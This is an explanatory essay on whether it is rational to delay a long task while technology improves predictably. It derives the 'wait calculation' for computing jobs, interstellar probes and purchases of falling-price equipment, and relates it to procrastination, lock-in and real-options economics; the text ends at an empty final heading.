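# Whether it is rational to wait for predictable technological progress before acting

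## The question and the ideas it needs

When the tools for a long task improve at a steady and predictable rate, someone who starts later can finish sooner. The wait calculation finds the starting date that gives the earliest finish. Its name comes from a 2006 paper on travel to the stars, but the same arithmetic applies to computing, investment, climate policy and AI research as much as to spaceflight. In each of these fields, it seems to imply that people should do nothing for now.

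Suppose a research group has money for one computer and wants to run a simulation that would take ten years on the best machine it can buy today. Should it start now or wait for a faster machine? Assume that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months. If the group buys now, it will have its answer in 120 months. If it waits 40 months, the same money will buy a machine more than four and a half times as fast, which will finish the simulation in about 26 months. By waiting, the group gets its answer about 66 months from now, four and a half years sooner than if it had started immediately, and is free to do other work for the first 40 months.

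On these terms the case for waiting is hard to fault, but they leave out a lot, including whether anyone needs the answer before then and who would build the faster machine if every customer put off buying.

### Doubling time, growth time and discount rate

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays the same however large the quantity becomes. If the speed of computers at a given price has a doubling time of 18 months, a computer bought at that price in three years will be four times as fast as one bought today, and one bought in ten years will be about a hundred times as fast.

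The growth time is the doubling time divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. For a doubling time of 18 months, it is 26 months, and waiting helps only if a job would take longer than that on current machines. Next month's machine will be about 4 per cent faster than this month's, so the first month of waiting takes about four and a half months off the running time of the ten-year simulation. Each further month saves less, because the saving is a percentage of a running time that keeps getting shorter. Once the simulation would take only 26 months on the newest machines, another month of waiting saves about a month of running time, so it no longer brings the finish forward. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory, gives the practical rule that a calculation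 taking less than 26 months on today's hardware finishes earliest if it starts today.

The rule also applies to journeys. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) uses the top speeds of vehicles, from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the space probe Voyager 1, to estimate that top speed doubles every 15 years, which gives a growth time of 21.6 years. If that trend holds, delaying the launch of a probe that could reach its target within 21.6 years would not make it arrive sooner.

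The best-known trend of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and projected a doubling every year until 1975. In 1975 he revised this to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's history page *1965*. The 18 months in the example come from a separate claim about overall chip performance by David House, an Intel executive, according to *Moore's Law*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The difference matters to anyone who is waiting, because a later buyer benefits from more computing power per dollar, which transistor counts measure only indirectly.

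The current pace of improvement is fairly close to the one in the example, at least for the chips that train and run AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys rose by about 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. At that rate, the group with the ten-year simulation should wait about three and a half years before starting, and it would finish about six years from now.

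Economists value an earlier finish using a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later benefit counts for less than the same benefit now. At 5 per cent a year, a result worth 100 on the day it arrives is worth about 76 today if it arrives in five and a half years, and about 61 if it arrives in ten. Discounting favours the group that waits in this case, because that group finishes first, although people usually think of discounting as a reason to act at once. It can count against waiting when a task yields benefits before it is complete, which a simulation may not do. A vaccination campaign, for example, protects people from its first week, so a late start delays that protection.

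### From a tunnel to a starship

The worry that better technology will overtake a long project is older than the calculation. In 1913 the German writer Bernhard Kellermann published *The Tunnel*, a bestseller about a railway under the Atlantic. In the novel, crews dig for 24 years before the two ends meet, and the first train runs two years later. It crosses in 24 hours, while a liner needs a week, but nobody wants to ride it because aircraft improved so much during the digging that people now fly between New York and Berlin in less than a day. Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022), a post on a blog about interstellar flight, presents the novel as an early version of the starship problem.

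Science fiction writers later moved the plot into space. In Don Wilcox's "The Voyage That Lasted 600 Years" (1940), a ship travels for generations to a planet that colonists in faster ships have already settled by the time it arrives. A. E. van Vogt's "Far Centaurus" (1944) became the standard example. In it, a crew sleeps through most of a 500-year flight to Alpha Centauri and finds the system full of people, who can now make the trip from Earth in three hours.

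These stories differ from the wait calculation, which deals only with progress that people can forecast. Van Vogt's crew loses to ships that fly faster than light, and nobody at the launch could have predicted when that breakthrough would come. Kellermann's diggers lose to a different technology from their own, and studying the speed of trains would have taught them nothing about aeroplanes.

In the Arizona paper, Gottbrath and colleagues treated the worry mathematically, half as a joke. They called the waiting "slacking", suggested spending it at the beach, and noted that the paper had taken two days to write, but their mathematics is sound. Each job above the 26-month threshold has one best starting date, so a group can wait too long or not long enough.

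Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, introduced two terms still used for this problem, the "wait calculation" and the incentive trap. In the trap, would-be voyagers may keep putting off departure as long as they can reasonably expect later ships to overtake them. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto, would take 12,000 years. In a passage that Centauri Dreams reproduces, he supposed that attainable speeds double every century. A crew that waits 690 years could then make the journey in 100, arriving 790 years from now.

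Kennedy came closer to arguing against waiting than for it. There is a departure date that minimises the total time spent waiting and travelling, and no later ship can catch one that leaves then. He called it irrational to hold back for fear that future technology will make the journey redundant. One reader of the blog compared the reasoning to Columbus staying at home because somebody would one day invent the jet airliner. Kennedy replied in the comments that this was not his argument. He wrote that, given any systematic growth, one can calculate how long to wait for the quickest arrival, and that in a race between groups of colonists, those who leave at the wrong time may come last.

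### Waiting, procrastinating and giving up

A person who postpones a task because of the wait calculation looks, from the outside, just like a person who is procrastinating. Psychologists tell the two apart by what the person believes. *Procrastination Among University Students* adopts Piers Steel's 2007 definition of procrastination as voluntarily delaying something one intended to do, despite expecting to be worse off for it. *Past Negative Consequences of Unnecessary Delay as a Marker of Procrastination* compares procrastination with strategic delay. In both, the person intends the act, thinks it necessary or important, and chooses to delay it, but only the procrastinator delays without need, aware of the likely harm and uncomfortable about it. Philosophers call this pattern weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains as acting freely and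 intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best overall. *Procrastination, depression and anxiety symptoms in university students* counts delay as strategic when other tasks matter more or when the task needs further resources before anyone can complete it. A ten-year simulation comes close to the second case, although it does not strictly need a faster computer.

People can adjust their beliefs to suit their wishes, so it helps that the wait calculation gives a starting date anyone can check. Suppose the research group repeats the calculation after 20 months. The simulation would then take about 56 months on a new machine, and the calculation gives a further wait of about 20 months, so the starting date stays the same as long as the trend holds. Someone whose starting date moves later with each recalculation, though the trend hasn't changed, is procrastinating.

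It is also reasonable, for a different reason, to wait for information that may change a plan or end it. For example, a space agency that could launch a probe now might wait because it does not know where to send it and expects a new telescope to show, within ten years, which nearby stars have planets worth visiting. Economists call the value of keeping an irreversible choice open its option value. The group with the simulation, by contrast, already knows what it will compute and, if the trend holds, how fast a machine it will have, so it can benefit from waiting 40 months even if it learns nothing new in that time. Real cases often mix the two, since a group that waits also finds out whether the trend holds.

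Giving up is also different from waiting. A would-be voyager may reason that somebody faster will get there first, conclude that his own choice makes no difference, and stay at home for good. The incentive trap leads to this when nobody calculates when to leave: the voyager has no date in mind and no longer means to go. The distinction is less clear when the wait is longer than a life. Another reader of Centauri Dreams objected that, for people alive now, putting off a launch for centuries is a decision to do nothing, because those born later will make up their own minds. The objection has considerable merit, since a wait of 690 years is a plan only if some institution can carry the intention across it, and the formula doesn't include one.

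### Three assumptions

Waiting helps in the way the example suggests only if the trend continues, it does so whatever the person waiting does, and a task already begun cannot adopt the better tools that appear later. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

Growth trends sometimes break. Heller worked out what follows if vehicle speeds keep doubling every 15 years, but he did not claim that they will. His trend line ends with the speed of Voyager 1 as measured in 2015, but a reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) pointed out that the probe left Earth in the 1970s. If its speed is dated to then, the trend has had no supporting data for forty years. Chips have improved far more reliably, but not evenly. The 49 per cent a year that Epoch AI reports is an average. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then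 roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. At a steady 6 per cent, the growth time would be about 17 years, and the group with the ten-year simulation should start at once.

Progress may also depend on the people deciding whether to wait. An outside-driven trend, which economists call exogenous, continues at the same rate whatever they do. An effort-driven trend, which economists call endogenous, comes from their own investment, production or research. The same trend can be outside-driven for one person and effort-driven for a crowd. A single university department that delays buying one computer has no noticeable effect on the progress of chips, but all buyers together do, because their money pays for the innovation on which, as Intel's *Press Kit* acknowledges, Moore's law relies. One commenter on Centauri Dreams had run a computation for a year on a $100,000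 machine in 1982, and reckoned that a three-year-old $400 home computer could now repeat it in under two hours. The commenter added that waiting for faster hardware worked in such a case only for someone who was not creating the hardware.

Some trends are clearly effort-driven. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months, about twice as fast as performance per dollar. The difference comes from buyers spending more every year, and that part of the growth would end if they all decided to wait.

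The remaining assumption is lock-in, the inability to switch to better tools partway through. For starships, this is almost unavoidable. Kennedy (2013) notes that once voyagers leave, their technology stays at the level of the day they left, while their resources run down. A group running a simulation can save its progress and continue on a newer machine. In the original example, it is locked in only because it has spent its whole budget on one machine. Suppose that it instead rents machines, always at the same price, and moves the job to the newest model as soon as one appears. With the same 18-month doubling, and ignoring the trouble of moving, a group that starts today finishes after about 45 months, 21 months ahead of the group that waited and bought, even though the trend held throughout and waiting did not slow it.

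## How to calculate the best time to start

The best starting date depends only on N, the time the task would take with today's tools, and g, the continuous rate at which the tools improve. The rate g is 1 divided by the growth time, so for computers with a growth time of 26 months, it is about 0.0385 a month.

If a group waits s months, its tools will be faster by a factor of e^(gs), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A task that would have taken N months will then take N·e^(−gs) months. Counting from today, the group finishes after

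T = s + N·e^(−gs)

As with the ten-year simulation, the finish comes earliest when one more month of waiting saves exactly one month of work. In calculus, this is the point where the derivative of T with respect to s, which is 1 − gN·e^(−gs), equals zero. That happens when e^(gs) = gN, so

best wait = (1/g)·ln(gN)

The second derivative, g²N·e^(−gs), is always positive, so this date gives the earliest finish and not the latest.

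At the best starting date, the tools are gN times as fast as today's, so the work takes N divided by gN, or 1/g, regardless of the size of the job. Computations that would take four years and forty years with today's tools both run for 26 months if each starts at its best date, though the larger one requires a longer wait. The wait and the work together take (1/g)·(1 + ln(gN)). Because this total grows with the logarithm of N, a job ten times as large finishes only 60 months later.

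When N is smaller than 1/g, the logarithm is negative and the formula gives a best starting date in the past. Gottbrath and colleagues addressed this in a footnote by declining to postulate "anti-slack". The earlier a job of that size starts, the earlier it finishes, so the best available date is today.

The paper's worked example finds the job for which a year off is the best wait, which is one that would take 41.2 months on current machines. After 12 months, a new computer is 1.59 times as fast and does the job in 26 months. The total is 38 months, about 8 per cent (3.25 months) less than starting at once. The ten-year simulation saves 45 per cent, and the saving falls to zero as a job approaches the threshold.

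Gottbrath and colleagues also worked out how long a group can wait without finishing later than if it had started immediately. Setting T equal to N and rearranging gives N = s/(1 − e^(−gs)). For the 41.2-month job the answer is about 26 months, so any wait shorter than that is at least slightly better than none. (The paper contains one slip here. It has a ten-month wait bringing a 40-month job forward by five months, apparently read off a graph, but the formula gives a little under three, which is the most that any wait can save on a job of that size.)

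The starting date does not have to be exact, because the curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. With a growth time of 26 months, a group that starts six months too early or too late finishes only about three weeks later than it could have. Starting a year too early delays the finish by 3.25 months, and starting a year too late delays it by 2.4 months. These delays are the same for every job large enough to be worth postponing. So if the trend holds, starting late delays the finish slightly less than starting early by the same amount.

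### Races and real computers

Daan Frenkel, a Cambridge chemist who works on molecular simulation, reached the same formula by thinking about competition. *Simulations* (Frenkel, 2012) considers a group tempted to launch a massive calculation before its rivals do, on a problem that current computers cannot quite solve. The group has unlimited use of the most powerful computer available on the day it starts, while its rivals wait for a faster one. The group that starts first wins if the calculation would take less than 2.17 years, but if it would take longer, the rivals can win by waiting for the right length of time. This threshold is the same as the 26 months in the Arizona paper. Frenkel advises against buying a computer for a calculation that will take several years.

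Frenkel called the calculation very oversimplified, and its result depends on the assumed rate of progress. He puts the growth in computing speed over the previous 60 years at a factor of about 10^15. That is 50 doublings, or one about every 14 months, which would lower the threshold from 26 months to about 21. He also notes that better algorithms have sometimes brought larger gains than better machines. A researcher in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict fairly well how large a system people would simulate in 2012, but could not have predicted the methods they now use to study rare events. Such an algorithm reduces N itself, but the formula can't include this because nobody can predict when the algorithm will arrive.

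Frenkel insists that the threshold refers to time on the clock, not processor time, and a project from the same period as the Arizona paper shows how much this matters. In *Computational Asteroseismology*, Metcalfe (2001) investigated what the insides of white dwarfs, the small, hot remnants of ordinary stars, are made of. Some white dwarfs pulsate in ways that depend on their internal structure. Metcalfe compared the observed pulsations of one of these, GD 358, with computer models, using a search method that repeatedly combined the best models to produce better ones. One model took about a minute on a reasonably fast computer, and a basic search needed hundreds of thousands of them, or more than two months of computing. A later test, with five adjustable properties, used 2.5 million models.

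Running 2.5 million models at a minute each would take one computer about 57 months. By the formula, a group with only that computer should wait 20 months and buy a new one, which would finish the job after 46 months in total. Metcalfe and his colleagues instead connected cheap personal computers, eventually 64 of them, for around $25,000. Together they ran about 60 times as fast as one, which cuts the 57 months to about 29 days. A job that short is far below the threshold, so waiting would only have delayed it. Metcalfe remarked that the same system would cost considerably less by the time he was writing, and less still the next day, but on these figures he had no reason to regret buying early.

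N has to be the running time on the best equipment the whole budget can buy. If the work divides easily among many machines, as Metcalfe's did, N can be a small fraction of the running time on the computer already on the desk. The wait calculation matters most for long jobs in which each step depends on the one before, because extra machines speed them up much less.

### Launching a probe

The formula applies to spaceflight if travel time replaces running time, because a faster probe reaches a star sooner, just as a faster computer finishes a computation sooner. Heller's 15-year doubling time, equivalent to growth of 4.72 per cent a year, is based on the 14 doublings in speed between the steam locomotive, at about 1 metre a second, and Voyager 1, at about 17,000. If that growth continued, which he does not predict, the best time to start a trip that would take 100 years with current technology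 would be 33 years from now. The trip would then take just under 22 years, and the probe would arrive 55 years from now.

Heller calls the threshold of 21.6 years the incentive travel time. It is the same for every destination. Reaching Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, in that time requires travelling at about 20 per cent of the speed of light.

The simple formula fails near the speed of light, because a probe already travelling at more than half that speed cannot double its speed. Heller therefore assumed growth in the probe's kinetic energy instead, at a rate that matches the historical doubling of speed when speeds are low. At higher speeds, each addition of energy brings a smaller gain in speed. For Alpha Centauri, the correction shortens the best wait only slightly, from 33.1 years to 32.8, and waiting stops being worthwhile once probes can reach 19.6 per cent of light speed. This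 is close to the 20 per cent proposed by Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to use lasers to push sails weighing a few grams. When Heller wrote, the project's nominal launch date was around 2040. Once such sails exist, anyone who wants to reach Alpha Centauri as early as possible should launch immediately.

More distant stars would still be worth a delay. Heller counts from the day a probe can first travel at 20 per cent of light speed, and finds that a probe to Sirius, 8.6 light years away, should wait another 13 years and leave at 36 per cent. It would arrive about 37 years after that day, while a probe launched immediately would take 43. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light years away, the best wait is 25 years and the best speed 57 per cent. That journey lasts 29 years, longer than the 21.6 that the simple formula would give, because at such speeds the same growth in energy adds only about 3.4 per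 cent a year to speed. Another year's wait therefore starts to save less than a year of travel earlier, while the journey is still long.

The 15-year doubling time is the weakest part of the calculation. Heller says his figures should be accepted only with reservation, and estimates that changing either the first or the last speed by a factor of two would shift the doubling time by about a year. But the first speed may be off by more than that. As a reader of Centauri Dreams objected, horses can gallop at 45 miles an hour over short distances, 20 times as fast as the locomotive. If the record starts from the horse, speed has doubled only about every 22 years, and the threshold rises from under 22 years to about 31. For the 100-year trip, the best wait only rises from 33 years to 36, but arrival comes after 68 years instead of 55.

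Arriving first also doesn't always make for the best mission. Another reader, who had heard Heller speak at a conference, reported him saying that a slower probe would have more time to photograph the planet Proxima b as it flew past. The formula counts a month of travel the same as a month of waiting, and leaves out anything the probe does when it arrives.

### Three dates for Barnard's Star

Accounts of Kennedy's results for Barnard's Star seem to contradict one another. In a 2006 paper, Kennedy puts the best departure about 635 years in the future and the journey at 145 years, assuming growth of about 1.4 per cent a year. Heller takes the 1.4 per cent to be growth in speed and reports a shortest total time of 712 years.

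In the derivation, a ship that leaves at the best date always travels for one growth time. If speed grew by 1.4 per cent a year, the growth time and the journey would both be 72 years. A journey of 145 years requires speed to grow half as fast, doubling about every 100 years. Kennedy used this rate in the passage that Centauri Dreams reproduced from the same paper.

Kennedy supplies the missing step in a later paper, *The Wait Calculation* (2013), which revisits the argument and draws out its consequences for colonisation. He applies the 1.4 per cent growth rate to the power available to a civilisation and lets speed grow as the square root of power. This makes physical sense because a ship needs four times the energy to go twice as fast. Power that grows by 1.4 per cent a year doubles in about 50 years and quadruples in about 100, so the speed it can give a ship of fixed mass doubles every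 century.

The table lists the different versions. An extra row, calculated here for comparison, shows the case where speed itself grows at 1.4 per cent.

| Version | What grows | Speed attainable today | Wait (years) | Journey (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy 2006, best date | power, 1.4% a year | 150 km/s | 635 | 145 | 780 |
| Kennedy 2006, century-long trip | speed, doubling every 100 years | 150 km/s | 690 | 100 | 790 |
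| Kennedy 2013 | power, 1.4% a year | 15 km/s | 967 | 144 | 1,111 |
| Heller's account of Kennedy | speed, 1.4% a year | that of New Horizons | not given | not given | 712 |
| Illustration | speed, 1.4% a year | 15 km/s | 534 | 72 | 606 |

The power growth and the speed of 150 kilometres a second in the first row are the values that reproduce Kennedy's 635 and 145 years. The New Horizons probe travels at roughly 15 kilometres a second, so Heller's stated assumptions should give about 606 years. It is unclear where the 712 comes from.

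The two 2006 rows are compatible. A crew that waits 690 years so that the trip takes only a century leaves about 55 years after the best time, and arrives about ten years later than a crew that left then. The 2006 and 2013 figures differ only because they assume different starting speeds. A tenfold difference in the speed ships can reach today changes the best wait by about 331 years, the time speed takes to grow tenfold, but doesn't change how long the journey takes. The precision of the 635-year figure therefore depends largely on the assumption that a ship could already travel at 150 kilometres a second.

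### Can a crew be sure of not being overtaken?

Kennedy's claim that a best departure date removes the incentive trap follows from the shape of the curve. Waiting to leave brings the arrival forward until that date and pushes it back afterwards. A crew that leaves too soon will therefore be passed, but no later ship can overtake a crew that leaves on the date itself. If the date has already passed, the best choice is to leave now, and no ship that leaves afterwards will overtake that crew either.

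For Kennedy, this makes the departure date a serious risk for anyone planning a colony, since only the first to arrive could count on a return on their investment. According to the passages in Centauri Dreams, crews who leave on the best date should expect to find nobody there and others following behind. Those who leave at another time and still find the place empty will know that growth has slowed or stopped, and that they may be alone for some time. A civilisation able to launch several ships could use the spread of arrival dates to recruit volunteers, since some would find neighbours already there and others would be joined later.

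This calculation depends on growth staying close to its average for centuries. Kennedy thought that economic collapse, disease and natural disaster had become less threatening, and that civilisation had probably passed the point where a setback could permanently damage its growth. He was equally doubtful about sudden leaps forward. He saw growth as the sum of progress in many connected fields, so a discovery in one is unlikely to move the total far from its trend.

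That argument may hold for the power available to a civilisation, but it is much less convincing for the speed of its fastest probe. Heller notes that speed records have jumped whenever a new technology came in, and his calculations for light sails show that this can easily happen without any growth in power. If the full output of China's Three Gorges Dam went into a one-kilogram sail for 100 seconds, the sail would reach 0.7 per cent of the speed of light. A ten-gram sail, a hundred times lighter, would reach 7.1 per cent with the same energy. On Kennedy's trend, that tenfold gain in speed would take 331 years.

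Suppose a crew leaves for Barnard's Star on the best date and expects to travel for 145 years. If a jump of this size came at any time in the first 130 years of the voyage, a new ship could make the trip in under 15 years and arrive first, even though the crew had chosen correctly on the evidence it had. Leaving on Kennedy's date therefore protects the crew from being overtaken only if progress is no faster than it expected. A light robotic probe could also overtake a heavy colony ship without any change in the growth of power, though the colonists might not mind that.

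### Why the result needs lock-in

The derivation assumes lock-in, meaning that a task keeps the speed it had on the day it began. This is nearly true of spacecraft. Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that people on a large, slow ship could still receive news from home by radio, and that a faster ship might catch up and meet them. News might well improve life on board, but the crew would need new engines and the energy to run them to gain speed. A light sail is even harder to speed up after launch, because the lasers push it for only the first few minutes of its flight.

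For computing, the assumption is much more doubtful. Frenkel called it somewhat unrealistic to suppose that nobody upgrades the computer once the calculation has begun. Removing it changes the answer completely. Take a group that starts now and always works on the newest machine, moving the job across at no cost. At time u its speed is e^(gu) times today's, so each month it gets through more work than the month before. The work it has completed by time T is the sum of these speeds from now until then, which comes to (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The job is done when this equals N, and solving for T gives

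T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gN)

For the 41.2-month job, the answer is 24.7 months. The group that waits a year, buys once and never upgrades needs 38.

The group with free upgrades finishes soonest if it starts immediately. If it waits s months, it finishes at (1/g)·ln(e^(gs) + gN), which gets later as s increases. Waiting adds no speed, because the better machine arrives on the same day whether or not the group has been working. Work done in the meantime brings the finish forward, though by less than the time spent on it, because the early machines are slow. A group that waits a year and then upgrades freely finishes the 41.2-month job in 30 months, including the wait, which is a little over five months later than if it had started immediately.

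The advantage of free upgrades over waiting grows with the size of the job, up to a limit of one growth time. For a very large job, the group that works throughout finishes at about the time the waiting group buys its computer. The ten-year simulation is close to that limit, because with free upgrades it finishes after 45 months, only five months after the waiting group would start.

One free replacement computer is enough to reverse the advice to wait. If a group starts the 41.2-month job today and switches to a new computer after 17 months, it finishes in just under 30 months, eight months ahead of the group that waited. In practice, theEscond machine costs money. If the group can afford two machines and divide the work between them, it finishes even sooner by buying both at once, because this reduces N to 20.6 months, which is below the threshold.

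This is why there is again a reason to wait when a budget can be spent only once. A buyer who spends it today must run the whole job at today's speed, because no money is left for a faster machine. Selling the old machine later doesn't help. If a given sum buys twice as much computing every 18 months, a used computer loses half its value in that time, because an equally fast new one then costs half as much. The buyer would get only enough from the sale to buy the same speed again.

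Splitting the budget doesn't avoid the problem either. Choose any finishing date more than one growth time away, and consider a single dollar. If the group spends it early, it buys slow computing that runs for a long time. If the group spends it late, it buys fast computing with little time left to run. The dollar contributes most when the group spends it exactly one growth time before the finish, and the same is true of every other dollar in the budget, so the group should spend them all on the same day. Someone who puts half the money into the 41.2-month job now and the other half in after 13 months will finish in about 39 months. That beats spending everything today, but it is a month worse than waiting a year and spending everything then. (A fixed deadline, where the aim is to get as much as possible done by a given date, leads to the same purchase date.)

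Renting lets a group move to newer machines without buying them, but the upgrades aren't free, because the rent has to cover the owner's loss in value. At this rate of progress, that loss is about 3.85 per cent of the purchase price a month. If the rent covered only that loss, with nothing for electricity, staff or profit, the price of one computer would pay for 26 months' use of an equally expensive one that was always up to date. The 41.2-month job would take 24.7 months on such a machine, so the group with that job should rent and start today. The ten-year simulation would take 45 months, which is more than the group could pay for. If it rents one machine at a time, it has to wait about 26 months, until machines are fast enough for 26 months of rent to cover the whole job, and it finishes after 52 months.

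Metcalfe's group was in neither of these positions. Metcalfe built the system in four stages, first with two computers attached to the one that controlled them, then a dozen, then 32, and months later the full 64, after the chipmaker AMD donated processors. The later machines ran nearly twice as fast as the earlier ones on the benchmark he judged closest to his own program. Each computer worked on its own models, so the group could add new ones to the system, and buying early did not prevent it from using faster machines later. The first two computers were also meant to test whether the system would work before anyone paid for the rest, a purpose the formula leaves out.

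## Falling prices and uncertain trends

The wait calculation finds the earliest finish, which suits someone who wants a single answer from a single computation. But many purchases pay off gradually. A solar panel starts saving money the day it is installed, so anyone who waits for a cheaper one gives up those savings in the meantime. The best date for such a purchase is the one that gives the greatest value after discounting.

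### When to buy something that keeps getting cheaper

A machine that yields b a year for ever is worth b/r on the day it starts work, where r is the discount rate. At 5 per cent, a machine that yields 100 a year is worth 2,000. Suppose it costs more than that today, but its price falls at a continuous rate of c a year. It seems natural to buy as soon as the price drops below 2,000, since the machine is then worth more than it costs.

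That is too early. If the price is P, a buyer who waits another year loses about b in income. But the buyer also keeps the money for that year, which is worth rP, and then pays about cP less. Waiting pays as long as these two savings together exceed b, so the time to buy is when

P = b/(r + c)

Calculus gives the same answer. A purchase after t years has a present value of e^(−rt)·(b/r − P₀·e^(−ct)), where P₀ is today's price. This value peaks when the price falls to b/(r + c).

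If the price falls at 15 per cent a year, the buyer in the example should wait until it reaches 500, about nine years after it passes 2,000. Someone who buys at 2,000 gains nothing, because the machine costs what it is worth. Someone who waits for 500 gains 1,500, which, discounted over those nine years, is worth about 945 on the day the price passes 2,000. As with the wait calculation, the exact date matters little, since buying two years too early loses only about 2 per cent of the gain.

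When prices fall faster, the buyer should hold out for a lower price but won't necessarily wait longer. If the price falls 30 per cent a year, the buyer should buy at 286, which the price reaches only six and a half years after it passes 2,000.

The case for waiting until prices fall depends on the machine yielding the same amount whenever the buyer installs it. That may be roughly true of a solar panel on a house, but it is not true of a computer that a company buys to rent out, if the rent for a given amount of computing falls as fast as the price of computers. Waiting then lowers income and cost in the same proportion, so the company should either buy at once or stay out of the business. A firm that sells computing by the hour can have good reason to buy today, even when a customer with a ten-year simulation does better to wait.

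### Waiting for information

The buyer of this machine knows every future price and waits only because the price is falling. Uncertainty is a separate reason to wait, and can justify delay even when nothing is expected to improve.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example in which uncertainty is the only reason to wait. A firm can build a factory for 800, now or later, that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for 100 today. Next year the price will move to either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the factory's expected income is worth 1,100 today, so building now brings an expected gain of 300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected gain worth 386 today.

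In this example, the factory does not get cheaper and the expected price of a widget stays at 100. If the firm waited a year and then built whatever happened, its gain would be worth only 272.7 today, 27.3 less than if it built now. Waiting is worthwhile because the firm can decide not to build. If the price drops to 50, the factory will be worth 550, and a firm that has waited can avoid paying 800 for it. That protection is worth 113.6 today, which leaves the firm about 86 better off after subtracting the 27.3 lost by waiting. The firm would lose less from a price drop if the factory cost less to build. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than 642 and wait if it costs more.

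Environmental economists had reached a similar result in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as developing a piece of wilderness. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they have a stronger case for leaving it alone for now. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

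Someone who waits doesn't always learn anything, though. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But some questions can only be answered by trying. Metcalfe's first two computers showed whether his system worked, which he couldn't have learned by leaving the money in the bank. In such cases, uncertainty is a reason to start early and small.

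McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how much better than break-even a project should look before anyone commits to it. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park. A government that postpones the canal can still build it later, but a government that builds it cannot restore the park. They assumed that the value of a project changes at random from year to year around a steady trend, and that the option to build never expires. If the project costs F, the best rule is to build when its value reaches

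F·ε/(ε − 1)

Here ε is the solution greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ, where α is the expected growth rate of the project's value, σ measures how much that value varies from year to year, and ρ is the discount rate.

Suppose the value has no trend, varies by about 14 per cent a year (σ² = 0.02), and the discount rate is 2 per cent. Then ε is 2, and the government should wait until the canal is worth twice what it costs. If the canal is worth exactly its cost today, building it now gains nothing, but the option to build it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the government should wait only until the canal is worth about 1.56 times its cost. McDonald and Siegel also found that a yearly chance of the project suddenly becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so it reduces waiting.

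They extended the formula to projects whose cost also changes. If there is no uncertainty and the cost falls at a steady rate, the formula reduces to the purchase rule b/(r + c). The buyer who holds out for 500 buys only when the machine is worth four times its price, a stricter requirement than the government faces with its uncertain canal. A predictable fall in price can therefore justify more patience than considerable uncertainty does.

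Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out this approach in a 1994 book that became a standard textbook. The approach's popularity led economists to ask how its option value relates to the one that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had described. Fisher addressed this question in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

### Buyers who expect something better

In *On technological expectations* (1983), an essay first published in 1976, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that it often makes sense for a firm to delay adopting a profitable new machine because it expects the machine to improve. The delay may look irrational to someone who assumes no improvement will come. Rosenberg thought economists had neglected these expectations when explaining why new technology spreads slowly.

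Balcer and Lippman's *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984) models a firm deciding when to upgrade its equipment. Improvements arrive at uncertain times, and the firm can't influence them. It revises its expectations according to how long ago the last one came. In the model, the firm should buy the best available version once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. It may also buy an unchanged version that it once rejected, because a long time without an advance gives it less reason to expect a better version soon.

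Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in an earlier proof of the claim that the faster a technology changes, the further a firm should let itself fall behind before buying.

Economists later studied how much the result depends on lock-in. According to Hoppe's 2002 survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a firm that can adopt only once should wait until the technology is worth clearly more than it costs. Ulrich Doraszelski showed that this also holds for a firm that can switch several times, as long as the number is limited. This is consistent with the simulation example, in which waiting stopped making sense only when upgrades were free or nearly free.

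There is less evidence about what buyers do. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found support for Rosenberg's claim among firms deciding whether to adopt new technology. Hoppe's survey describes a much longer delay in the American steel industry. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but the first major American producer did not adopt it until 1964. Four years later it accounted for only 12.2 per cent of American steel capacity. By 1980 its share had reached 80 per cent, which suggests that it was profitable for most producers in the end.

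Doraszelski argued that producers may have waited for the furnace to become good enough. The figures alone can't establish this, since other causes would produce the same delay. Firms may have been good at running their old furnaces and reluctant to lose that advantage, or they may have wanted to see how the new one worked for other firms first. The steel case shows that buyers can wait fifteen years or more, but it is weak evidence that they followed anything like the purchase rule.

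### How reliable the trends are

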